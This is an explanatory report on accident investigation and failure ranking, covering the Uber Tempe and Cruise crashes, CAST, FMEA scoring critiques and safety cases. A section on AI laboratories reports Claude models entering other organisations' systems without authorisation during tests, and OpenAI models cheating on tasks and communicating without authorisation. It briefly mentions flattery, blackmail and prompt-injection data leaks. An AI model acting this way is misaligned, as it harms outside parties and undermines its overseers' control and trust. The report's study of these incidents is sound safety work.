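The board listed three contributing causes at Uber: poor procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It called these "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". The board also named the woman's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

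The board named one person first in its statement, but none of its six recommendations concerns her. Two went to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle administrators and one to Uber. The board evidently thought the most useful changes could be made by organisations it had named only as contributors or, in NHTSA's case, had not named in the statement at all.

Its evidence was not wholly independent of those organisations. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were formal parties to the investigation, and Uber supplied the data behind the timeline. However, the investigators compared Uber's record of the car's movements with the one in Volvo's control modules, and the two matched. They could not check the classifications in the same way, because only Uber's system had recorded them.

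### Two reports on one Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had concealed the dragging. Cruise then hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the root cause of the accident and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how the company had dealt with regulators and the media.

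Exponent identified three errors (Carrier Management, 2024). The car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Together these errors led it to keep driving when it should have made an emergency stop. The human driver caused the first collision, but the dragging needs a separate explanation, which an inquiry limited to who caused the accident could have missed.

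The lawyers' report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, draws on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current or former staff and contractors. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Those who gave the briefings did not mention it and planned to let a full video "speak for itself", but in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly. The lawyers also found that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision.

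The report is frank, considering that the company under investigation paid for it. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that, as a consequence, the chief executive resigned, nine other executives were dismissed and 24% of jobs were cut.

The client still set the questions for the investigation. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the law firm worked for both Cruise and GM, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about GM's. The lawyers interviewed no regulators, so their account of the disputed meetings relies mainly on one side's memories and documents. They could not determine from computer records which video Cruise had shown the Department of Motor Vehicles.

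They also left the assessment of the cars' safety and the company's safety processes to people with engineering expertise. The three errors Exponent identified were all within the car. If an account of the Tempe crash had been divided in the same way, one report might have covered the discarded positions and delayed braking, and another what Uber told Arizona. Both reports could easily have omitted the decision to remove the second operator.

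### The case against a single cause

Some safety researchers would object to the first sentence of the Tempe finding, no matter how good the evidence for it is. Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in complex systems, argued that such accidents need several contributing causes, none sufficient alone, so it is a mistake to call one of them the root cause. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues that investigators construct a cause by choosing where to look, and that an inquiry should start from "human error" rather than conclude with it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that accidents happen when a system fails to control how its parts interact, and that what investigators call the "root" is only the point where they stopped looking.

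In the Tempe crash, the car reported no failure in any sensor or system. Its designers had programmed the software to discard old positions, delay braking and not to brake hard, so a search for a broken part would have found nothing.

Under the counterfactual test, too, the operator is only one of several possible causes. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, but so might a second person in the car, Volvo's braking system, or software that retained the woman's earlier positions. Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time.

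The board's own analysis provides the strongest evidence against putting the operator first. The board described long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and said that people are very poor at watching for rare failures. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. If another operator would probably have stopped paying attention too, replacing her would not prevent the next crash, so her inattention is not a root cause by the usual definition.

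This argument has a limit, because streaming a television programme against company rules is more than letting one's mind wander, and the board called her long glances a deliberate distraction. The company checked so rarely that nobody knows how many of her colleagues did the same.

### Leveson's method applied to Tempe

Leveson's general model is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), and the version for investigating accidents is CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). Both treat safety as a control problem. A thermostat controls a room's temperature by switching on the heating, but it needs a temperature reading to do so. Similarly, a manager responsible for safe driving needs a way to influence drivers and information about how they drive.

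An investigator using CAST begins with the harm and the rule that should have prevented it, such as "a test car must not hit people". The next step is to draw everyone and everything that helped to enforce the rule, from the software up to the government. For each of these controllers the investigator asks what it was responsible for, what it did, what information it had, and why its actions seemed reasonable at the time. The investigator then examines how the controllers affected one another. Applied to the board's findings, the method gives roughly this picture:

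| Controller | Responsibility | Gap in control or information |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Avoid people on the road | Lost track of the woman's movement; could not brake hard merely to soften a crash |
| Operator | Watch the road and take over | Was looking down; received no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Uber's test division | Supervise operators and manage risk | Had recordings of operators but rarely watched them |
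| Arizona | Protect the public during tests | Required no safety plan, so had none to review |
| NHTSA | Oversee vehicle safety | Received assessments only from volunteers and did not evaluate them |

The table shows that each controller relied on another without checking it, and that the whole arrangement depended on the attention of one employee, which nobody was measuring. The software relied on the operator to handle emergencies but had no information about where she was looking. Uber also relied on her but did not watch the recordings. Arizona required less when a car had a person inside, as if that person's presence were a safeguard.

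Investigators using CAST also examine why people's choices made sense to them. The operator had learned from dozens of uneventful trips that the car could manage. Uber's engineers had reason to fear false alarms, since a car that brakes hard unnecessarily can cause a rear-end crash. Managers thought it was safe to remove the second person because they saw only that the tablet had reduced the work of taking notes. Each decision weakened a safeguard that another decision depended on.

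AcciMap, which the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1997, arranges similar material in a layered causal diagram. Physical events and the actions of front-line staff are near the bottom, company decisions are above them, and regulators and government are at the top. Arrows connect causes to effects across the layers. One path for Tempe would run from Arizona's lack of an approval process to Uber's unreviewed plan for a single operator, then to the operator's unnoticed phone use and finally to the collision. An AcciMap is easier to read than a control diagram, but CAST is better at revealing missing information, such as the unwatched recordings, because it requires investigators to examine feedback at every level.

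### Where an inquiry may stop

Defenders of root cause analysis reply that every inquiry has to stop somewhere. Uber's lack of a safety department had causes too, perhaps competition between developers or the wishes of investors, and those had causes of their own. Investigators can sensibly stop at causes that somebody can act on, because the purpose is to prevent another accident.

That answers the objection that the stopping point is arbitrary, but it makes the stopping point depend on who is investigating. Uber could act on the operator's behaviour by dismissing her, and had dismissed nine others for using their phones. A company that stopped there would have found a cause it could act on, but left the next operator in the same position. A better rule is to stop only when the proposed change would still work with different people in the same jobs.

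The systems methods have their own weakness, because the evidence usually becomes thinner higher up the diagram. Volvo could simulate its brakes and Thatcham could run track tests with a dummy, but nobody can rerun 2018 to see whether an approval process in Arizona would have changed the outcome. The NTSB notes that no comprehensive study has measured whether state rules of this kind make testing safer. "Inadequate safety culture" is even harder to test as a cause, because an investigator who knows that a crash happened can find poor culture in almost any organisation, and organisations that never had a crash can have it too.

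The two sides agree on much of what to do. Both accept that the accident had several causes, would look beyond the person nearest to it, and judge an inquiry by whether its changes prevent a recurrence. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time, kept Volvo's braking system on, made the software retain earlier positions and removed the braking delay. It also created a separate safety department. Both Leveson and a defender of root causes could support all of these changes. They would still disagree about whether a report should open by naming the operator, which matters because many readers remember only the first sentence.

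### Outside review at AI laboratories

AI laboratories have begun to invite outsiders to examine serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

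Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, so the configuration mistake passes the counterfactual test. The company could have stopped there, and in its first account, on 30 July, it came close. It described the first three incidents, the only ones it then knew of, as nearer to operational failures and said the models appeared to have believed that everything was simulated. The September assessment withdraws that explanation because it relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. It names two alignment problems instead:

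- *Biased reasoning.* The models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that they were on the real internet.
- *Recklessness.* They were willing to take harmful actions in order to complete a task.

Some of the evidence comes from experiments that an accident board could not run on a human operator. Anthropic's researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, from chosen points in its run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. A sincere belief that it was in a simulation therefore cannot fully explain its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7, in another incident, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead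 much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

The researchers also searched the training process for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The behaviour appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that the exercises were not directly rewarding it. Adding more alignment exercises reduced the behaviour on a separate test but, as with the blackmail, this does not show where it came from.

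Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, before METR's review began, staff assembling records for it came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

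OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces a July security incident partly to training in which cheating on tasks and unauthorised communication between AI agents had become more common. It reports that the security firm CrowdStrike advised OpenAI, while METR and Redwood Research separately investigated the models' behaviour.

These arrangements give outsiders far more than a published postmortem does, but they differ from an accident board's powers in where the access comes from:

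| | NTSB on Tempe | Quinn Emanuel on Cruise | METR on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Federal law | The client's permission | An agreement with the company |
| Main evidence | Data from Uber and Volvo, phone records, tests at the site | Company documents and staff interviews | Transcripts and staff |
| Time | 20 months | 3 months | 8 weeks, extendable if both agree |

METR may understand language models better than a transport board would, and eight weeks with willing engineers may be more useful than a year of formal requests. But an agreement with Anthropic does not require anyone else to cooperate. An outside partner built all the tests in which the incidents occurred, and the organisations whose systems Claude entered have evidence about the damage. The NTSB, by contrast, could get evidence from Volvo, the police and the state of Arizona to check what Uber had supplied.

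METR also depends on Anthropic to tell it which records exist. Anthropic overlooked a set of transcripts in its own files, and an outsider would find it hard to ask for records that the company itself had missed.

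## Ranking failures by severity, frequency and detectability

The NTSB spent 20 months investigating one crash. A company whose model answers millions of requests a day has far more failures than it can investigate that thoroughly, so it needs critical analysis to decide which to investigate first.

The best-known method is failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA). Aircraft builders, car makers and hospitals adopted it from the armed forces, according to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025). Many users call it FMEA even when they include the ranking.

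### The procedure

Details vary between industries, but a team usually works through six steps:

1. Choose a system or process, and bring together people who know different parts of it.
2. Map its components or steps, and state what each one should do.
3. List the failure modes of each, with their effects, their causes and any existing checks.
4. Score each failure mode.
5. Rank the failure modes and assign corrective actions, starting at the top.
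6. Carry out the actions, then score again.

ReliaSoft's *Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, a software maker's help page, names two common ways to do the scoring. One is criticality analysis in the strict sense, which works with measured failure rates. A standard formula for the criticality of a failure mode is

C = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the component's failure rate and t its operating time, α is the share of its failures that take this form, and β is the probability that such a failure causes the loss being assessed. Suppose a car's camera fails twice in a million hours, a quarter of those failures freeze the picture, and a frozen picture has a one in ten chance of causing a collision. In 10,000 hours of driving, the expected number of collisions from this failure mode is 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.000002 × 10,000 = 0.0005. Engineers then compare this number across failure modes of similar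 severity.

Teams that lack such failure rates often use the second method, the risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection difficulty

Each score usually runs from 1 to 10, so the product lies between 1 and 1,000. *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* (2021) defines severity as the seriousness of the failure's worst effect, occurrence as how likely its cause is to arise, and detection as how likely the existing checks are to catch that cause. A detection score of 10 means the checks will probably miss it.

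Some industries use shorter scales. In *Multi-Agent Optimization for Safety Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Gürcan, Yakymets and colleagues (2024) score each factor from 1 to 4 in an example about a train detection system. The loss of current from a generator has a criticality of 6, above their threshold of 2, so they recommend sturdier components and a backup. The threshold is of little use for setting priorities, though, because 60 of the 64 possible combinations of scores exceed it.

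### A template for machine learning pipelines

Engineers at Torc Robotics, a self-driving vehicle company, and TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, have adapted the method to machine learning. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, treats model development like a manufacturing process, in which any step can go wrong. Their pipeline has eleven steps: request, collect, import, validate and preprocess the data; train, tune, analyse, deploy and validate the model; and analyse feedback from its use.

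The template is a table listing failure modes for each step, possible causes and known good practices. The team adds the three scores, the effect on the wider system, the recommended actions and the person responsible. Guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" help people think of causes. In the preprocessing step, for example, people might use "missing" to identify poor handling of missing values, which can bias the model. The suggested remedy is a standard procedure for cleaning data.

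The first step lists incomplete data requests as a possible failure and suggests setting conditions for collection, such as the time of day. This would have helped the makers of the pedestrian detector that missed children at dusk. Schmitt and colleagues also recommend returning to the table after a failure in the field to check whether somebody neglected one of the listed causes. The table then gives investigators a list of candidate causes, much like a fishbone diagram.

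Some of the remedies fit their failures poorly. For delays in importing data, the template lists checks on data quality, which would not make the data arrive sooner. For unforeseen effects of scaling up a deployed model, it lists more scalable computing infrastructure, which keeps the service running under heavy use but does nothing about a fault that now reaches more people. Schmitt and colleagues leave a demonstration of the method to future work, so they offer no evidence that teams who use the template have fewer failures or rank them well.

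### A medical example with numbers

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, go further and score failures on scales from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. In their example, a model detects tumours in a scan, and physicians interpret its output and decide on treatment. Occurrence runs from 1, for failures in fewer than 0.01% of cases, to 10, for more than 5%. Detection difficulty runs from 1, if fewer than 0.01% of failures go undetected, to 10, if more than 20% do. Severity runs from "no effect" to "catastrophic".

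| Cause of failure | Occurrence | Severity | Detection difficulty | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware breaks down | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Input is unsuitable for the model | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Model is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Physicians receive a faulty output | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |

A model that is not robust can fail after small changes to its input. Mercolli and colleagues showed this by altering a liver scan so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Their own model then outlined the liver badly. Their scores in the table are only illustrative.

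The last two rows can describe the same wrong output. Its detection difficulty is 10 at the model's own step, where nothing catches the error, and 2 at the next step, where physicians look at the scan themselves. A failure's score therefore depends on where the team separates one step from the next.

Mercolli and colleagues connect the steps with a fault tree, in which a wrong output leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians fail to notice it. They would therefore lower the detection score in a second round. If it fell from 10 to 3, the RPN would drop from 240 to 72 with no change to the model. The lower score is reasonable if physicians examine every scan carefully, but less so if they stop looking closely because the model is usually right, as the operator in Tempe stopped watching the road. Mercolli and colleagues advise against relying on one safeguard and recommend that hospitals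 regularly test the model on their own images, including corrupted ones.

### When the graver failure ranks lower

Suppose a team scores two failures of a self-driving car:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection difficulty | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car does not brake for a child | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| The car brakes hard for a shadow | 4 | 6 | 5 | 120 |

Needless braking has the highest RPN. If the team discussed only failures above a cut-off, it might not discuss the child at all. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, for instance, hospital staff examined only failures with an RPN of at least 100, partly to keep the number of failures manageable.

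The underlying problem is that the scores are ordinal, meaning they indicate only order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily two and a half times as bad. The team could label its worst category 25 instead of 10 without changing the order. The RPN for the child would then be 25 × 2 × 3 = 150, and the ranking would reverse.

The steps on a scoring scale can be very uneven. In *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability*, an occurrence score of 2 means once in six years and a score of 10 means more than once in an eight-hour shift, so a score five times as high represents events over 6,500 times as frequent. Scales also differ between hospitals. A failure that staff catch 75% of the time gets a detection score of 3 in that intensive care unit and 10 on the scale that Mercolli and colleagues use.

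Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, list further oddities of the RPN. The 1,000 combinations of scores produce only 120 different RPNs, and 60 and 120 can each arise in 24 ways. A one-point increase in one score also changes the RPN by different amounts, depending on the other two scores. A failure with severity 3, occurrence 8 and detection difficulty 8 has an RPN of 192, as does one with severity 8, occurrence 3 and detection difficulty 8. Raising the severity by one point increases the first RPN to 256 but the second only to 216.

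Averaging several people's scores does not help, because an average also assumes equal steps between scores. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) makes this point in an appendix and adds that multiplication can give too much weight to middling scores, though the report still uses the RPN.

Critics also question the severity and detectability factors. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that severity is usually rated on a single scale from 1 to 10, which covers annoyances, loss of minor functions, loss of main functions and threats to safety. The paper also asks, "Is the risk of a hazard less severe just because we can detect it?" The answer depends on when the hazard is detected, and in the Tempe crash it was detected too late.

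### How far teams agree

Even a sound formula would be unreliable if the scores depended on who gave them. In 2009, Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams each analyse the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team found about 50 failure modes, but only 17 were common to both. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, reports that the first team's RPNs totalled 1,165 and the second's 4,518, and that the teams disagreed on the five most important failures. One team made 26 recommendations and the other made 39, but only nine matched.

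The teams came from two hospitals in the same organisation, so some of the difference may reflect different working conditions. But people within the same hospital can also disagree. Koh, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time gated proton therapy*, asked three medical physicists in Singapore to score 96 failure modes in a cancer treatment. The intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement, ranged across the seven parts of the treatment from 0.83 to 0.95 for severity and from 0.46 to 0.95 for the RPN.

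Agreement fell when three radiation therapists joined the three physicists in rating two of the parts. Agreement on detection dropped from 0.95 to 0.39 in one part and from 0.89 to 0.30 in the other. The physicists may have agreed because they viewed the work in the same way. Therapists run the machine and may see different warning signs. A patient's irregular breathing had an average risk priority number of 207 among the physicists and 142 among all six raters, so the choice of raters can easily move a failure across a cut-off.

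In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre scored 34 failure modes individually. For half of these, at least one of the three scores varied by more than 5 points. The staff then met and agreed on common scores.

Shebl and colleagues also compared their teams' work with incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents over three years, nine were of kinds that neither team had listed, including seven missed doses. The teams also expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while the staff who reported similar incidents expected them about once a year. The reports are an imperfect standard because staff do not report every mistake. Still, the missed doses were a large gap in the teams' lists, and a scoring method can rank only the failures that a team has listed.

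All these teams had long experience with their work. Younus and colleagues note that the method becomes speculative for new technology without a history of failures, and many machine learning systems have no such history.

### Other ways to rank

The simplest alternative is to sort by severity and use the other scores only to break ties. The British radiotherapy centre also ranked its failures in this way, and its figures fit the formula

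100 × (severity − 1) + 10 × (occurrence − 1) + (detection difficulty − 1)

The top failure by RPN was coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily during imaging (severity 5, RPN 400). Ignoring a failed check of the radiation dose came second (severity 9, RPN 360). Sorting by severity reverses the two, with scores of 479 for the coaching and 839 for the dose check. For the self-driving car, the formula gives 912 for the child and 354 for the shadow. But sorting strictly by severity also ranks a severity-9 failure that happens once a century above a severity-8 failure that happens every day.

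Action priority tables are a compromise. The American and German car industries introduced them in 2019. A team looks up its three scores in a table, which rates the need for action as high, medium or low. Severity counts most and detection least. Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026), in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, compared this with the traditional rule in radiotherapy, which selects failures in the top quarter by RPN or with a severity of at least 8. Nine physicists from different Canadian centres scored 63 failure modes, and the researchers combined the scores in three ways:

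| Scores used | Selected by action priority | Selected by the traditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Averages | 8 | 24 |
| Worst score from any physicist | 38 | 30 |
| Lowest occurrence, highest severity, average detection | 7 | 30 |

Rangel and colleagues favour action priority because it took less than half the time and, in their view, depended less on differences in scoring. The second claim is open to doubt, since the number of failures selected by action priority in the table varied from 7 to 38. Comparing this variation with the traditional rule's is somewhat unfair, because that rule selects the top quarter, which is always about 16 of the 63 failures, whatever their scores. This is a weakness of the traditional rule, because adding other failures to the list can change whether a failure is labelled high-risk.

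The short list of seven also left out a collision between the machine and a patient, despite its severity score of 9. The researchers had combined the scores in that way to avoid overlooking rare but grave failures, but some of these ranked lower because the method used the lowest occurrence score.

A risk matrix leaves out detectability and places each failure in a grid of severity against frequency, often coloured from green to red. The grid is easy to read, but a single box can cover a very wide range of losses. If one box covers 1 to 100 failures a day that cost $10 to $1,000 each, the daily loss could be from $10 to $100,000.

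Car makers use a related method for hazards, adding ranks for severity, exposure to the situation and how well a driver could control it. Adding makes more sense than multiplying here because the scales are roughly logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the underlying quantity. If each step is a factor of ten, adding ranks 2 and 3 corresponds to multiplying 10² by 10³. But *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* criticises the exposure scale as ambiguous. Exposure to dusk, for example, could mean the share of driving time spent at dusk, which is small, or the number of trips that include dusk, which may be large for commuters in autumn.

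Expected loss avoids ranks altogether:

expected loss per year = failures per year × share not caught in time × cost of each

The intensive care unit's scales can convert the car's scores into rough quantities. An occurrence score of 2 means once in six years, and a detection score of 3 means that checks catch about 75% of cases, so an uncaught failure to brake for a child happens about once in 24 years. An occurrence score of 6 means once a month, and a detection score of 5 means that checks catch about 55%, so uncaught needless braking happens about 5.4 times a year, or about 130 times as often. Needless braking should rank first only if failing to brake for a child is less than about 130 times as bad, which few people would accept.

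This calculation makes the disagreement explicit, but someone has to put a value on a child's life and estimate the frequency of something that may never have happened. If the true frequency is once in two years instead of six, the factor of 130 falls to 43. An estimate of expected loss can look more exact than an RPN but depend on equally rough guesses.

### What learned systems change

The frequency of a failure depends on exposure, meaning how often the system meets the conditions that trigger it. Suppose a model handles 10 million requests a day and fails on 1% of a slice that makes up 0.1% of them:

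10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 100 failures a day

The failure occurs in 0.001% of all requests, so it gets the lowest occurrence score on the scale that Mercolli and colleagues use. It gets the highest score on the intensive care unit's scale, which counts events over time. With a severity of 8 and a detection score of 5, the RPN is 40 on the first scale and 400 on the second. For a busy service, the number of people harmed is usually a better guide to priorities than the percentage of requests that fail. The failure rate within the slice also matters, because the same few people may be affected repeatedly.

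Silent failures make the detection score hard to assign accurately, because a team has to estimate how many failures its checks miss but usually knows only about those that somebody found. Suppose monitoring has caught 50 failures and customers have reported another 5. The checks seem to catch 91%, which is a detection score of 1 on the scale used in the intensive care unit. If 200 more failures went unnoticed, the checks really catch only 20%, and the score should be 9. Failures that mostly go unnoticed can therefore get the scores meant for those that are easiest to detect. Planting known faults, as in the tests of diagnostic tools, could give a better estimate.

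A hospital physicist who loads the wrong scan harms one patient, but a faulty model update can affect every user on the day of its release. Rangel and colleagues point out that none of the three scores covers how many people a failure affects or how long it continues. All seven failures on their short list affect one patient at a time. The list leaves out the wrong part installed in a treatment machine, which could affect everyone treated on it. Rangel and colleagues suggest adding a fourth score for the number of people affected. It would be better to estimate the number itself, because a fourth score would repeat the mistake of multiplying ordinal scores.

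Small harms can add up in the same way. If 2% of 10 million daily answers each waste a minute of someone's time, the total is about 3,300 hours a day, although each failure alone would get a severity score of 1 or 2. Teams can easily dismiss such failures before a release, as OpenAI did when it launched the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. Adding up the harm corrects for this, but it is not obvious that any number of wasted minutes equals a death. A team can avoid that comparison by ranking injuries and lost time on separate lists.

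### Severity ratings for AI systems

Microsoft publishes severity ratings for vulnerabilities in AI systems, which are weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The ratings depend on the consequences of an attack more than on the technique:

| Attack | Circumstances | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a text make the model leak a user's data or act on the user's behalf | The user need not do anything | Critical |
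| | The user has to click or take part in some other way | Important |
| Copying a model through its normal interface | The model is confidential | Critical |
| | The model is for general business use | Important |
| | The model is already public | Low |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | The data are confidential | Moderate |
| | The data are for general use or public | Low |

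Microsoft's general rating system covers severity, and the company uses a separate index for the likelihood that someone will exploit the weakness. This avoids multiplying the two, but the first two rows of the table still partly reflect likelihood, because an attack that needs no click is more likely to succeed.

Failures without an attacker fit this scheme badly. Siva Kumar and colleagues listed both deliberate attacks and accidental failures, such as reward hacking and incomplete testing. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) covered only the attacks in Microsoft's guidance for sorting reports of machine learning problems. The company's current classification includes harmful content, but it is used only to determine whether a report is in scope for investigation and has no severity ratings. An answer that helps someone make a chemical weapon and an answer that contains a slur can both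 be in scope, with no ranking to show which to handle first.

Scales for AI incidents in general are less settled than those for security. Legal definitions of a "serious incident" mainly determine what a company has to report, and give little help in ranking the many failures that don't meet the definition. Security scales also suit accidents poorly because they measure things like unauthorized access and leaked data, neither of which occurs when a detector misses children at dusk.

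### Before and after the cause is known

Teams often rank failures before any have occurred. In a six-month hospital trial described in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff completed eight analyses. Four concerned new processes, three changes to existing ones, and only one started from reported harm. Staff had proposed another eleven, seven of which they abandoned for lack of time. Westgard cites an estimate that a typical analysis takes 96 working hours, with eight people attending eight 90-minute meetings.

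After a failure, a team needs a quicker ranking to decide what to investigate. It knows the effect and can count the reports, but two of the three scores in a risk priority number (RPN), occurrence and detection, describe the cause, which the team has not yet found. It makes more sense to rank failures by severity and the number of people affected, and leave detection out. Once the team knows the causes, it ranks the failures again to decide what to fix.

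The two rankings can differ greatly when several failures share a cause. Suppose a card company finds five problems with its fraud model:

| Failure | Loss per week | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks genuine payments by travellers | $9,000 | Too few foreign payments in the training data |
| Misses fraud shortly after midnight | $4,000 | Time-zone error |
| Blocks payments on the last day of the month | $3,500 | Time-zone error |
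| Counts some payments twice | $3,000 | Time-zone error |
| Sends alerts a day late | $2,500 | Time-zone error |

The blocked travellers rank first until the company knows the causes of its failures. The time-zone error then ranks first, because correcting it saves $13,000 a week and may take a day, while collecting more foreign payments takes months. But the company might never have found the error if it had investigated only failures that cost at least $5,000 a week. Grouping failures that share a feature, such as the time of day, before applying a cut-off reduces this risk.

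An ordinary failure mode table has one row per failure and does not show when a single repair would address several of them. Gürcan and colleagues propose software that would choose the best set of repairs within a budget, but they report no results, and their first version does not yet handle repairs that address several failures.

Several causes can also combine to produce one failure, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o's flattery. If removing any one of them would prevent the failure, the team can choose the easiest or safest to remove. The RPN is a poor guide to that choice, because halving the occurrence score and halving the detection score reduce it equally. Rangel and colleagues argue that prevention usually works better than an extra check, which is one reason they prefer a table that gives detection the least weight.

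A trivial failure can also deserve a higher rank because of its cause. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins in metaphors would rank near the bottom on its own, but OpenAI's account suggests that a reward meant for one personality had influenced how ChatGPT wrote in all of them. The effect of a reward that favoured something harmful could have spread in the same way.

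## How the two steps fit into assurance

Ranking failures and finding their causes protects people only if someone acts on the results and checks that the action worked. Both steps are therefore part of assurance, the work of producing evidence and argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. In safety-critical industries, the argument is often a safety case, which sets out claims about the system, the evidence for each claim and the reasoning that connects them. A failure in use is new evidence, and whoever maintains the safety case has to work out which claims it affects.

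### The closed loop

The standard model is the failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), which the United States government developed and introduced across its defence agencies in 1985. People report each failure on a standard form, engineers look for the root cause, and the organisation carries out and verifies a corrective action. Engineers call this a closed loop because the results return to the people who build and run the system.

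For a learned system, it helps to divide the loop into seven steps. The hypothetical pedestrian detector that misses about six in ten children in the half hour after sunset might go through them as follows:

| Step | What happens | What the next step receives |
|---|---|---|
| Report | A test driver reports that the car did not brake for a child | Time, place, software version and sensor recordings |
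| Rank | The team rates the failure as severe and finds 40 similar recordings | A priority, and the conditions the cases share |
| Contain | The company stops driving after sunset | Time to investigate, and an untouched copy of the model |
| Find causes | Engineers find few children in low light in the training data, and no mention of age or time of day in the data requirements | Causes, with the evidence for each |
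| Correct | The team rewrites the requirements, collects new images and retrains | A new version, and a prediction of what should improve |
| Verify | Testers try new dusk scenes and everything the old version could do | Failure rates with margins of error |
| Update the safety case | The team revises every claim that relied on the old data | New assumptions to monitor, which tell people what to report |

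Containment comes before the search for causes because it only has to stop the harm. In an emergency, it should come before ranking too. But containment can destroy evidence if engineers overwrite the failed model, and it can remove the pressure to finish the investigation. For example, once the cars are no longer driven after sunset, complaints stop whether or not anyone has found the cause.

The prediction in the fifth row makes the diagnosis testable. If a shortage of dusk images caused the misses, adding such images should improve detection of children at dusk but make little difference for adults at noon. If the new version improves equally on both, the team has probably made the detector better in general and may have misunderstood the failure.

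### Where the frameworks place the two steps

Burton starts from a safety contract:

for every input i, A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

A stands for the assumptions about the system's surroundings, M(i) for the system's output and G for what the system guarantees. A contract for the detector might assume roads with a certain minimum of light, and guarantee that the detector never misses a nearby pedestrian in more than a set number of consecutive images. Nobody can check every input, so engineers have to infer from four kinds of evidence that the system keeps its guarantee frequently enough:

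1. The measured failure rate.
2. Tests of particular weaknesses, such as whether errors come in clusters or follow from small changes in the input.
3. The share of dangerous errors that safeguards catch during operation, for example by comparing camera and radar.
4. Measures taken during design, such as stricter criteria for training data.

Root cause analysis links these kinds of evidence. A failure found in the first leads to targeted tests in the second, and the results of those tests show whether a better safeguard or better training data would help. Engineers repeat the cycle until the argument is convincing. Burton expects that for many applications the argument will not be convincing unless people also restrict how they use the system.

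Burton leaves it to others to establish whether the assumptions hold in operation. This is a large gap for root cause analysis because the failure rate in the contract covers only inputs that meet the assumptions. If the contract assumes daylight, failing to detect a child at dusk does not raise the measured failure rate.

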